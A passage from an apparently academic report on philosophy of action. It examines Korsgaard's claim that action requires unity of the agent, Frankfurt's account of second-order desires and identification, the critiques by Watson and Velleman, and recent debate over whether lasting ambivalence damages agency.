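Korsgaard also relies on Kant's distinction between two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint we explain and predict what people do, and from the practical standpoint we decide what to do. She regards both as legitimate and inescapable. Anomaly objects that accepting both invites contradiction. From one standpoint Picasso at seventy-five is the same person as Picasso at twenty-five, and from the other he isn't. If truth depends on the standpoint, nobody can describe people as they really are. Perhaps Korsgaard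 means only that believing in one's own unity is a sensible thing to do, as a mother might do best not to believe the evidence of her son's crime. But that would not count against Parfit's theory.

Korsgaard has a better answer than either of these. Parfit says no deep fact unites the two Picassos, and Korsgaard says they are one agent because they carried on one life. These claims are compatible, just as a state can be nothing over and above its citizens and still have signed a treaty forty years ago.

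Korsgaard can't make practical unity independent of the theoretical facts. Green (1999), in *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity*, points out that I can be the same agent in three months only if I will still have some perspective on the world by then, and that is a theoretical matter. Anomaly observes that practical reasoning constantly takes such facts for granted, such as which train goes to Brooklyn. If the parent knew that in ten years she would remember nothing of her present life and care about none of the same things, resolving to regard that future woman as herself wouldn't give the two of them one life. Korsgaard's unity therefore depends on something like Parfit's links.

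Parfit's example of a divided life is a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who means to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to grow more conservative with age, so he signs a contract that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. Anomaly thinks that the prospect of such an alien future self can justify binding himself this way. In *Self-constitution* (2009), Korsgaard describes the nobleman as being at war with himself, because he treats his own future reasons as obstacles. Chappell (2010) explains in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* that, for Korsgaard, if his wife can hold him to giving up the land, he ought to be able to hold himself to it. He should also ask now whether his later opinions will be justified, and not merely predict them.

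This is good advice, but following it doesn't guarantee unity over time. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, notes that a supremely virtuous person might have strong evidence that she will later suffer a moral collapse, and might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. She would be plotting against her future self just as the nobleman does. The nobleman's contract is still a deliberate and effective action, and he makes it because he can't count on being united later.

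### A constitution in place of a battle

The 1989 argument gives a deliberating person a reason to think of herself as a single agent. Korsgaard later makes the stronger claim that only a united being's movements are actions. Her argument for this relies mainly on the contrast between the Combat Model and the Constitutional Model, introduced earlier.

Garnett illustrates the constitutional idea with Canada. If a Canadian political commentator demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, that is one citizen's opinion. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada demands it, because the constitution gives the minister, who may be no stronger or wiser than the commentator, the role of speaking for the country on such matters.

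Something similar distinguishes a person's actions from the effects of forces inside her. Appetite's job is to make proposals, and reason's job is to consider them and give or refuse the person's assent. If thirst moves the man's hand to the cup without going through reason, only a part of him has moved it, as when a citizen attacks a foreign ship on his own initiative. If reason considers the thirst and approves it, the whole man drinks. On the Combat Model, by contrast, a victory for reason is just one force beating another. It is hard to see why the man should regard that victory as his own doing if he wouldn't regard a victory for thirst that way.

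The idea of an office fills the gap in Plato's argument about the thirsty man. It also means that an action can be a person's own even when reason doesn't oppose desire, so drinking can be as much the man's doing as refusing to drink.

Korsgaard holds that all agency requires unity, but she thinks that animals get theirs from instinct, whereas people have to make their own. Chappell quotes her as saying that an animal's instincts are its principles and make up its will. They shape how it sees the world, so it nearly always knows already what to do. A person who feels an impulse to run is aware of the impulse, and this awareness raises the question of whether to run. Korsgaard compares the change from instinct to self-consciousness to the expulsion from the Garden of Eden. Self-consciousness divides us into a part that has the impulse and a part that must decide about it, and we have to reunite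 ourselves by choosing.

### Choosing for this occasion only

Korsgaard holds that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. Garnett sets out two requirements that Korsgaard derives from this. An agent must be effective, so she has to take the means to her ends, a demand Kant called the hypothetical imperative. An agent must also be autonomous, meaning that the movement comes from her and not from something at work in her. Korsgaard connects this with Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims they can will as universal laws. A maxim states an act and its purpose, such as "I will go to the bar in order to see my colleagues". To will it universally is to regard the act as worth doing for that purpose in all relevantly similar circumstances.

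Her argument that every agent must do this is an argument against "particularistic willing", which means choosing for one occasion with no implications for any other. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious being can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. If she has two incompatible desires and chooses between them, she needs some principle that favours one.
3. She must regard this principle as expressing herself. If she saw it as one more force inside her, she would be a spectator at a fight between three forces, and the result wouldn't be her doing.
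4. A principle covers more than one case, so in choosing by it she commits herself about similar cases.
5. Suppose that someone chooses with no such commitment. He acts on this desire now, and nothing follows about any other time.
6. Then nothing in him is distinct from the desire he is acting on. When the next desire moves him, nothing is distinct from that one either.
7. So he is only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", and there is nobody there to do the willing.

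The conclusion is less demanding than it sounds. Korsgaard says that our maxims are only "provisionally" universal. No one can foresee every case, so an agent may revise a maxim when she meets a good exception. The parent can go for a drink because it is a colleague's last day, without committing herself to going every week. Even "I shall do whatever I feel like, because I feel like it" counts as a universal principle. Unlike the particularistic willer, someone who lives by it treats his inclinations as reasons.

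Garnett doubts the third step. Korsgaard contrasts principles with desires, but a person can also identify with a desire about her desires, such as a wish to be moved by kindness. She then experiences that wish as expressing herself rather than as a third force. Korsgaard might reply that the person could step back from this wish and see it as just another impulse, but people can step back from their principles too. Korsgaard answers that regress by claiming that some principles are part of what it is to act at all. Garnett points out that she can't use this claim here, because the argument is supposed to prove it. He thinks that in practice people avoid Hamlet's fate by breaking off their reflection and acting on whatever principle or desire they still identify with.

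Garnett also asks why the thing a person identifies with must be general. His example, taken from Frankfurt, is a mother who has concluded that she has better reasons to give her child up for adoption than to keep the child. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she can't, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to act on her desire to keep this child, and she has no view about other mothers or about any child she may have later. Garnett compares her desire with a child's desire for his blanket. The child knows that it is a blanket, but he doesn't want another one, even one exactly like it. It would be strange to deny that the mother acts.

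Still, the parent isn't quite choosing for a single occasion. She wants only this child, but keeping him means keeping him tomorrow and next year as well. For a purer case, suppose that she goes for a drink one evening and goes home on another just like it, and can't point to any difference between them. Korsgaard's argument seems to imply that nobody made these choices, but it is more natural to say that the parent made both arbitrarily. She counts as an agent who can make them because the rest of her life is full of commitments. The argument does raise a doubt about whether a being could make only choices like these, since it is hard to say what would make them all one being's choices. So it supports the claim that a reflective agent needs some general commitments, but not that every action must express one.

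### Bad action as defective unity

If acting just is following certain principles, it is hard to see how anyone could act against them. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, and anyone who builds one is trying to meet that standard. A leaky house is still a house, although a bad one, and it stops being a house only when it fails altogether. In the same way, an irrational action can come close enough to the standard to count as an action. Unlike a house, an agent has to make herself. In a later paper, Korsgaard argues that Aristotle can't account for moral responsibility because his virtues don't explain how a person makes herself the agent she is.

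This answer requires unity to come in degrees, but the argument against particularistic willing allowed no middle ground, because a person either had some principle or was a heap of impulses. Korsgaard takes her degrees from books 8 and 9 of the *Republic*, where Plato describes how a good city and a good soul decay. The best soul, the "aristocratic" one, is ruled by reason. Below it comes the timocratic soul, which lives for honour, and then the oligarchic soul, which cares about money and prudence. The democratic soul treats all its desires as equals and follows whichever is strongest at the moment, and in the tyrannical soul a single desire has enslaved the rest. Each of these souls has a principle, so each can act. But Korsgaard thinks that all except the aristocratic soul will lose their unity in some circumstances. A man who lives for honour, for example, may do well until the right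 action is one his neighbours despise.

Her fullest example is a democratic soul, a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in to look at it, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home, where his head hurts too much for him to study. He hasn't studied, read the book or had a drink, and he has hardly had a walk. He closely resembles the first creature, since each of his choices is a reasonable response to his strongest desire but undoes the one before.

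Garnett asks in what sense Jeremy lacks unity. He doesn't break his principle, because his principle is to follow his strongest desire, and he does so all evening. He doesn't fail to take the means to his ends either, because he gives up each end when he stops pursuing it. He lacks a lasting commitment to anything in particular. But if that is the fault, the tyrant should be the most united of all, since he pursues his one object whatever happens, yet Plato and Korsgaard both rank him last. A better constitution wouldn't have protected Jeremy either. If the book had been a rare edition he wanted to give his father, and he had been in love with Neil, he could have been perfectly just, made the same choices for good reasons, and had the same wretched evening.

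I think the ranking mixes two of the senses of "unified" from the start of the report. Jeremy's choices undo one another, so he lacks coherence. The tyrant's choices are coherent, but they satisfy only one of his motives. The third creature, which stays at the water with its cold at 9, has the tyrant's fault, and the first creature has Jeremy's. Both live badly, but it isn't obvious that their faults belong on one scale, or why the tyrant's should be the worse one, since the third creature at least gets to drink.

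Garnett objects more generally that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. For there to be an agent at all, she needs only some procedure by which a part can speak for the whole, but she then judges constitutions by how well they unify, which is a more demanding kind of unity. He points out that Frank Gehry's home in Santa Monica has parts that deliberately clash, and that republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions, but neither is defective for that reason. Every house and every constitution must be one thing in some sense, but not in every sense. The more demanding kind of unity might be a merit in an agent, as imagination or agility is, but someone can lack such merits and still be an agent. This amounts to the weak claim, and I don't see that Korsgaard's argument rules it out.

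### Wicked people who get things done

An obvious objection to Plato's claim that a thoroughly unjust person can't act is that wicked people often seem to act extremely well. Chappell mentions Milton's Satan, Shakespeare's Richard III and Vito Corleone in *The Godfather*, but replies that these are fictional characters. Real tyrants tend to be less impressive. In his later years Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals for the rest of the morning and slept in the afternoon, while Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. Chappell suggests that the great crimes of history happen mostly when efficient and honest people do what wicked and ineffectual ones tell them.

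Two men aren't much evidence, and Chappell concedes in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. Even if the suggestion is right, it doesn't help Plato much, because a regime in which efficient people carry out a wicked leader's orders acts very effectively as a whole. Likewise, the robbers in the band have to be fair to one another to rob a village, but they needn't be fair to the villagers. If a soul is like a band of robbers, the justice it needs in order to act is justice among its own parts, which seems compatible with treating other people abominably.

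Korsgaard tries to connect the two kinds of justice through the idea of public reasons, which have force for other people as well as for the person who has them. Suppose that you and I both want the same object. If reasons are private, I can admit that you have as good a reason to shoot me as I have to shoot you, and still try to shoot first. Korsgaard thinks that nobody can treat reasons like this within her own life. Unless my later self and I treat each other's reasons as reasons, we will be like the two gunmen. So a person who stays unified over time must already have public reasons, and she can't ignore the reasons of others.

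Garnett answers with a variation on the Russian nobleman. Suppose the young man's reading has convinced him only that every nobleman has a duty to look after his own serfs. This reason is private, since it gives nobody else a reason to look after *his* serfs. He can still use it to judge what his older self ought to do, and to regard that older self as irrational if he keeps the land. If private reasons are enough for this, a person can stay unified over time without taking any interest in the reasons of strangers.

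Chappell finds the same gap in the case of Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. He seems to gain integrity in Plato's sense, by giving his life the shape he cares most about, but to lose it in the moral sense. Chappell guesses that Korsgaard would say it depends on which Gauguin he decides is the real one, provided that he decides rightly. Chappell remarks that this sounds as much like existentialism as like Kant. The answer also depends on a standard for deciding rightly, which unity alone doesn't provide.

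### The shmagent

Korsgaard's project is a form of constitutivism, the view that the standards for good action come from the nature of action. In 2006 David Enoch raised what has become the best-known objection to it. He imagines someone who hears the whole argument and grants that acting may require aiming to constitute oneself, but asks why he should act. This person is happy to be a "shmagent", who does things very similar to actions without having that aim. Someone deciding between chess and a slightly different game, "shmess", needs a reason to choose chess before its rules matter to him. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise have authority over us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that constitutivism can't supply that reason.

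Korsgaard holds that we cannot choose whether to act, because choosing not to act is itself something we do. Enoch doesn't think this helps, since someone forced to play chess may still see no reason to try to win. Defenders of constitutivism often reply that the shmagent, who claims to be outside agency, is already doing what agents do when he asks for reasons. This works against a shmagent who argues, but Enoch can ask for reasons himself, and he has never claimed not to be an agent.

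*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies to the objection while conceding less. It argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons with real authority even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. A parent has reasons to be home by bedtime because she has children, whether or not she had any reason to become a parent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from. Some constitutivists had located it in the fact that we can't escape being agents. I find the comparison with the parent persuasive, but it would show only that the standards of agency can bind agents, not that unity is one of those standards.

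Enoch's objection concerns authority, so Korsgaard could lose that argument and still be right that action requires unity. But the shmagent also raises another problem for the strong claim. Suppose that he catches his train every morning, brings up his children and pays his taxes, all without aiming to unify himself. If this is possible, then denying that he is an agent is just a decision about how to use the word "agent". If it is impossible, some part of such a life must require unity, as studying does for Jeremy. Unity would then be necessary because of what it lets a being get done. But the second creature, which finishes each trip before it switches, gets both water and warmth by persistence alone. Korsgaard can say that instinct gives this creature all the unity it needs. In that case, the unity that action requires is only the persistence to finish a walk, which a being can have while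 its two needs conflict at almost every step.

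## Frankfurt: desires about one's own desires

Frankfurt counts a spider's walk across a table as something the spider does, so he would count the second creature as an agent. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he asks what people have that such an animal lacks, and answers that people have desires about their own desires. Watson (1982) reprints the paper alongside his own reply in *Free Will*, and much of the later debate goes back to that exchange.

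### Wanting, willing and wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so someone can want to do a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, and while wanting something else much more. People therefore have many first-order desires at any time, and most of these lead to nothing. For Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves him, or would move him if he acted, "all the way to action". This can differ from what he intends. If the parent leaves her desk fully intending to catch the train but goes to the bar out of a desire for company, that desire was her will.

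A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he can't get any if the craving comes. He may currently have no desire for the drug at all.

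A man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act, and so to be his will. He must already have that desire, or he couldn't want it to prevail over his others. Frankfurt calls wanting a desire to be one's will a second-order volition, and he thinks that only beings with such volitions are persons. The volition needn't be a moral judgment, and Frankfurt allows that someone may form it capriciously.

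It is less clear what these higher desires do. Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, notes that people normally show that they want something by trying to get it, and asks how anyone would try to get a desire he lacks. Wanting the desire is evidently not enough. Jech reads Frankfurt as implicitly answering that only someone whose will is free can usually turn his second-order desires into effective first-order ones. Other people may have second-order volitions that have no effect.

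### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be his will. He tries everything he can think of to resist the drug but always fails. The craving is literally his own, but Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, because he has sided with the desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls taking sides in this way "identification".

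The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to restore it. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that the addict takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so. He says the craving is effective both because the man is addicted and because he wants it to be effective. Jech's question is awkward here, because the addiction would be enough without the wish.

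The last addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may have the same two conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this craving to move him. Whatever he does will frustrate one desire or the other, but he can't win or lose the struggle between them because he isn't on either side.

### What the wanton lacks

Frankfurt defines wantons as *agents* who are not persons, so he rejects the claim that all agency requires unity. A wanton can have conflicting desires, reason well and deliberate about how to get what it wants. It can even have second-order desires, as long as they are like the doctor's. It lacks only a preference about which of its desires should move it.

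All four creatures are wantons in this sense, including the one with a schedule. The fourth creature can turn back for a good reason, but it has no opinion about whether thirst is a motive it would like to act on. So a wanton's life can be well organised, which Frankfurt sometimes seems to forget. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he says that animals and small children do whatever their most insistent impulses move them to do. He grants that an insect dodging a swat behaves intelligently, but he denies that animals make decisions, because making up one's mind is something a mind does to itself. In 1971 he had allowed that some animals appear to deliberate and to decide based on prior thought, which seems closer to the truth. The second creature keeps walking toward the warmth when its thirst is already the greater need. We could call its need for warmth "more insistent"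 because the creature acts on it, but then the claim that animals follow their most insistent impulses would be trivial.

In his lecture notes *Free Will XII*, Holton finds it a little arbitrary to deny that an adult without second-order volitions is a person. Frankfurt partly agrees, admitting in a footnote that his use of "person" is somewhat arbitrary for creatures with second-order desires but no second-order volitions. The choice of word matters less than whether a wanton's actions belong to it in a weaker way than a person's do.

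This is hard to judge in ordinary life, because people rarely stop to consider whether they approve of a desire such as wanting lunch. Frankfurt said in 1971 that adults may be more or less wanton. In the 2005 lectures he treats identification as the default, with people accepting most of their desires without noticing. On this view, eating lunch is fully the person's own action, but she is also very close to being a wanton. The difference must be that she, unlike a wanton, would object if she found something objectionable in herself.

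### Why should a higher desire speak for anyone?

The unwilling addict's craving lacks agential authority, since acting on it doesn't count as fully his own doing. Frankfurt gives the authority to the desire that the addict wants to be moved by. But wanting to be moved by it, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, is itself another desire that the addict finds in himself. Watson asks whether someone couldn't be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevails. If he could, adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Holton mentions Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who is indifferent to strawberries but wants to want them because it would be socially useful. That desire is of a higher order than the indifference, but it is hard to see why it should represent the person better.

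One could say that a third-order desire has to approve the second-order one. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, describes the choice that Frankfurt then faces:

- Every desire needs approval from a higher one, so the series never ends and nobody ever acts freely.
- The series stops somewhere, but the stopping point is arbitrary.
- Something other than its level gives the top desire its authority, so the hierarchy doesn't explain authority after all.

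### Watson's alternative

Watson chooses the last option and says that a person's values provide the authority. He takes from Plato the idea that reason is itself a source of motives, because to think something good is already to want it to some extent. Other wants arise regardless of what the person thinks is good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act for other considerations to outweigh. Frankfurt agrees about such cases. A man who suddenly finds that he wants to kill the son he loves doesn't have even a weak reason to do it, but he does have to decide whether to accept the desire or disown it.

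More often people value what they want, but not as much as they want it. Watson therefore distinguishes two systems. A person's valuational system consists of the ends and principles he would defend when calm, and together with his beliefs it yields a judgment about what to do. His motivational system is whatever moves him to act. He acts freely when his action comes from his values, as the unwilling addict's does not. Watson thinks that animals have only one source of motivation, their appetites and passions, and that God would also have only one, his own judgment, so neither could conflict with itself as people can. By this standard the four creatures have no disunity, although their needs conflict almost everywhere.

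Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of deliberation backwards. The parent at the office door asks whether to go home and needn't ask which of her desires she would like to act on. If she decides she should go home, she will also want her desire to go home to be effective, but that second-order volition follows from her judgment about going home.

Watson argues that an agent's values represent him because he can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. If he rejected them all, he would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent. This is a good reason to think that an agent must identify with some of his values, but it doesn't follow that his values represent him better than his desires do in every conflict. According to Holton, Watson later accepted that people can freely do something they don't value as best, because it is fun or thrilling. The parent could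 judge that she ought to go home, go to the bar instead, and enjoy the evening without feeling overpowered. The mother who can't sign the adoption papers is a stronger example. She judges that she should sign, but it would be strange to call her attachment to the child an outside force.

Watson raises another difficulty for Frankfurt's account and concedes in a footnote that it also applies to his own. The citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from childhood, might have exactly the wills they want and live by their values. Frankfurt accepts the consequence. He thinks that if somebody deliberately addicted the willing addict, both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In the 2005 lectures he says that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with what they find in themselves, however it got there. Korsgaard, by contrast,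 thinks it matters whether a man made himself braver or a surgeon did it without his involvement.

### Commitment, decision and satisfaction

Frankfurt saw the danger of a regress in 1971. He said only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop people from looking for ever higher desires before they identify with any. But he thought a person could end the series without stopping arbitrarily. If someone identifies *decisively* with his desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and the question of whether he wants to want to want this doesn't arise.

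Watson replies that this merely forbids further questions. If the commitment is what matters, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, so the second-order desire is unnecessary. Peeters (2016) reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later called the notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure" but didn't accept that the stopping point was arbitrary.

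In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compares evaluating one's desires to checking a sum. Someone checking a sum could go on forever, but she can reasonably stop when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Likewise, a person can stop evaluating his desires when he finds no conflict and expects none. If he does find a conflict, he can decide in favour of one desire and make it fully his own. The other desire may persist, but Frankfurt says the conflict is now between that desire and the person himself. Someone who commits himself to a desire without reservation in this way is wholehearted.

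The comparison with checking a sum explains why nobody needs endlessly many desires to back up the one he acts on, but it doesn't explain authority. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and the checks are evidence of that answer. Frankfurt thinks that a decision partly *makes* a desire the person's own, so the person has no independent answer to get right. Holton adds that the comparison doesn't fit someone who is in conflict and has to choose, and that Frankfurt never analyses this choice in terms of desires. If deciding is just something the agent does, Frankfurt is relying on what he set out to explain.

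Chen objects that a person could decide wholeheartedly on a whim, just because he feels like it. Frankfurt does allow identification for no reason at all. But a whim can be a person's own, as when someone picks a flavour of ice cream, so the example shows only that wholehearted decisions may lack justification. Chen's other objection is better. Two dieters, Jones and Joe, both want to drink Coke and both think they shouldn't. Jones usually sticks to his judgment, and Joe usually gives in. Both are conflicted, but we would hesitate to say that neither acts freely. Chen proposes that to act freely, people need only identify "weakly" with a desire, by actively endorsing it, and that wholeheartedness makes their actions freer.

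Frankfurt changed his account again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he says that a person identifies with a desire by being satisfied with it. Peeters quotes his definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This stops the regress because being satisfied isn't a further desire or act, so it doesn't need to be endorsed.

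But the wanton has no inclination to alter his condition either. On Jech's reading of Frankfurt, the wanton isn't satisfied with his desires, because he never considers whether he is. So satisfaction must mean the absence of any wish to change in someone who does reflect on himself. Even then, satisfaction may be too easy to achieve. Frankfurt says that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. The unwilling addict might give up after twenty years, too tired even to wish to be different. By Frankfurt's test the craving now seems to be fully his own, but it became so by wearing him out. Peeters objects that such a passive state also fits badly with Frankfurt's view that people actively make themselves persons.

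In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt says that someone's will is free when there is "volitional unanimity" in him, meaning that the desire he acts on agrees with his higher-order volitions. This unity doesn't require all of his desires to agree. A desire that he has disowned doesn't count against it, however strongly he feels it. Peeters doubts that people can disown desires so easily. He imagines a student who envies a rival's better grade but identifies with his wish to congratulate the rival. The student may only be protecting a flattering picture of himself, and the envy is still his. Frankfurt concedes that it is his in what he calls a gross literal sense. Other philosophers think that some people do better to remain ambivalent than to disown one side of themselves.

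Frankfurt thinks that reflection creates the need for this unity. People lose the spontaneity of animals when they step back from their desires, and become whole again when they accept themselves. Korsgaard tells nearly the same story about the Garden of Eden, but she thinks that people reunite themselves by acting on principles, whereas Frankfurt thinks they can do it by accepting what they happen to care about.

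### The missing agent

Velleman complained that the agent seems to play no part in Davidson's theory. Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, quotes him describing the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

Velleman thinks that Frankfurt was right to look for something more, but that identification can't supply it. If identifying with a desire is something the agent does, we still need to know what her doing it consists in. If it is just another desire occurring in her, she may be as estranged from that desire as the addict is from his craving.

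Velleman asks instead what an agent does when motives conflict. She considers them as reasons and puts her weight behind the one that gives her the better reason. He assigns this role to the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose the parent's desire for company has a strength of 5 and her desire to go home a strength of 4. With only these motives, she would go to the bar. But she sees that she has better reasons to go home, so her desire to act in accordance with reasons, which has a strength of 2, is added to that side. The motives for going home now total 6 against 5, so she goes home, and this is what we describe as overcoming her strongest desire.

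This account also distinguishes two kinds of failure. The unwilling addict wants to abstain, and his desire to act in accordance with reasons supports abstaining, but his craving is stronger than both desires together, so he takes part in the struggle and loses. The man who hurt his friend out of resentment never considered his resentment as a reason, so he took no part in any struggle.

Velleman's proposal stops the regress at the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from any other desire and ask whether she has reason to act on it. But if she asks this about the desire to act in accordance with reasons, she is already acting on it, so she can't disown it by reflection.

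But people can't always get rid of an obsessive thought either, and Frankfurt takes such thoughts to be clear examples of things that merely happen to a person. A man might weigh every decision so long that he misses most of what he is deciding about, and wish he cared less about reasons. Velleman can rightly say that the man has reasons for this wish, and that the desire he complains of is at work even in his complaint. But this shows only that he can't escape the desire, not that it represents his own point of view.

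Velleman's account at least explains how someone can act against her strongest desire while her motives still conflict, since one motive can determine what she does without eliminating the others.

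## Whether lasting ambivalence damages agency

A woman who has given up smoking may still want a cigarette badly. On Frankfurt's view this needn't divide her, because she has disowned the craving. Even if she gives in, it remains clear what she really wants. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, contrasts such a smoker with Sergio, who has been going out with David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, and they like the same silly television shows, but David groans when Sergio wants to discuss what the shows mean. Sergio suspects that his attraction to David is shallow, but also that he is being a snob. Part of him wants to stay and part wants to leave, and he hasn't disowned either wish.

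Frankfurt calls this ambivalence. An ambivalent person identifies with motives that she can't satisfy together, and nothing in her settles which should take priority. She cares about both sides, so she isn't indifferent. Ambivalence also differs from indecision, because Sergio could decide tonight to stay and still be ambivalent tomorrow.

Many motives can clash without dividing a person, as when someone choosing between a steak and a vegetarian meal has an ordinary desire for both. Rodogno (2017) argues in *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* that even someone who notices a contradiction in her own attitudes isn't yet conflicted, because she may not care or may drop one of them. To be conflicted, she has to be attached to the things involved, so that what happens to them affects how she feels.

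A person also stops being ambivalent when she ranks her motives. Frankfurt says that identifying with a desire means giving it some place among one's preferences, however low. If the parent at the office door accepts both wishes and puts her children first, she isn't ambivalent, although she may be sorry to miss the drink. She is ambivalent only if she accepts both wishes and can't rank them.

### Frankfurt's case against ambivalence

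Frankfurt calls ambivalence "a disease of the will" and thinks that a healthy will is wholehearted. He argues that a divided will defeats itself, and in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he compares it to a self-contradictory belief. Anyone who believes a contradiction is bound to be wrong about something. He thinks a person with a divided will is likewise bound to fail, because their motives push them in opposite directions at once.

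He also argues that ambivalence leads people to betray themselves. In his later work he holds that some concerns are so central to a person that she can't bring herself to act against them, or even to try to become someone who could. He thinks these concerns make her who she is, and that she acts autonomously only when her choices come from them. Someone with two such concerns is in danger of betraying herself, because circumstances may force her to give one up.

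Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek fleet against Troy. A goddess has stilled the winds at Aulis, and he must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon the expedition. He loves both his daughter and his army, so he betrays himself whatever he does. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) quotes Frankfurt's conclusion that, in a sense, the man Agamemnon had been "no longer exists" afterwards.

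Frankfurt concedes that it is sometimes reasonable to feel drawn in several directions, but he denies that anyone should want ambivalence for its own sake.

### Does a divided will defeat itself?

The first creature defeats itself by shuttling between positions 4 and 5. Conflict alone doesn't explain this, because the second creature has the same conflicting needs and reaches both the water and the warmth. The first creature fails because it responds to the conflict by reconsidering where to go at every step.

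Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, makes a similar point about people. He adapts the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value his life there. Gunnarsson imagines that Brasco can't reach any overall view of how the two lives compare, not even that they are equally good. If Brasco worked at night for the gang he was trying to destroy by day, he would undo his own work. But if he were a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends, nothing he did in one city would cancel what he did in the other, though he would still be trying, and failing, to decide between the two lives.

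A defender of unity can reply that Brasco's lives still oppose each other, since he promotes justice from Monday to Friday and undermines it on Saturday. Gunnarsson accepts this and denies only that the particular actions are self-defeating. The defender can add that Brasco must have settled something, or he would never get on a plane. This is right, but he has settled only where to be on which day, not which life he values more. Frankfurt's comparison of ambivalence to contradictory beliefs obscures this difference, because a person can want two incompatible things without attempting both at once.

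Sometimes a person can act on both sides of her ambivalence together. The parent might stay for one quick drink because her colleagues matter to her, and leave after it because her children do. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, thinks philosophers have relied too much on cases in which the opposed attitudes are cut off from each other and defeat each other.

Rodogno gives Frankfurt a better argument than the one from self-defeat. He describes an academic who doesn't have enough time for her teaching, writing and family. She brings her frustration home, scolds her children for things that used to make her smile, and starts to resent her husband. If this goes on, she may come to see him permanently as selfish. The case is invented but familiar enough to make it believable that lasting conflict can spoil the things a person is torn between. But she doesn't yet realise that her attachments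 are the source of the trouble, and some of the damage seems to come from this. It is also not clear that she would be better off if she stopped caring about her work or her family.

### When both sides deserve to count

Velleman objects that Agamemnon's story does have a sequel, in which his wife murders him when he gets home. The story would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed Iphigenia had not survived to face her mother. Frankfurt could answer that he means the ruin of Agamemnon's character, not his literal death. Even so, Agamemnon loses what he loves because of the situation at Aulis. Disowning his love for his daughter beforehand would have let him kill her without betraying anything he cared about, but it would hardly have been better.

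*In praise of ambivalence* (Coates, 2023) goes further and argues that good agency regularly requires ambivalence. To act well, a person must be able to recognise and respond to what matters. When two things matter and she can't have both, this ability will often leave her divided between them. Her divided will is then working properly, and Coates thinks it needn't stop her from resolving what to do.

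On this view, wholeheartedness can itself be a defect. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the chorus describes how Agamemnon changes once he has decided to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Martha Nussbaum, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), reads the chorus as blaming him less for the decision than for the spirit in which he carries it out. He treats Iphigenia like an animal for slaughter, as though his decision had ended her claim on him.

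The defender of unity can say that Agamemnon lacks regret, and that regret doesn't require ambivalence. He could have ranked the expedition above his love for his daughter and still grieved for her. Gunnarsson himself says that someone who has reached an overall view but feels the loss of the other option is no longer strictly ambivalent. So Coates needs cases in which a person sees the situation correctly and still can't rank her options.

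In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that conflicting desires can both be appropriate and that it can be reasonable to leave them unresolved. In another paper, they ask whether ambivalence can also be good for a person. It may be good for Sergio, who would be miserably lonely without David and prefers a relationship with mixed feelings to none. They don't think one odd case would refute Frankfurt's ideal, so they look for a recognisable pattern of cases. Driving on the right is safer on most of the world's roads, for example, but driving on the left is safer throughout Britain. Likewise, many people are in Sergio's position.

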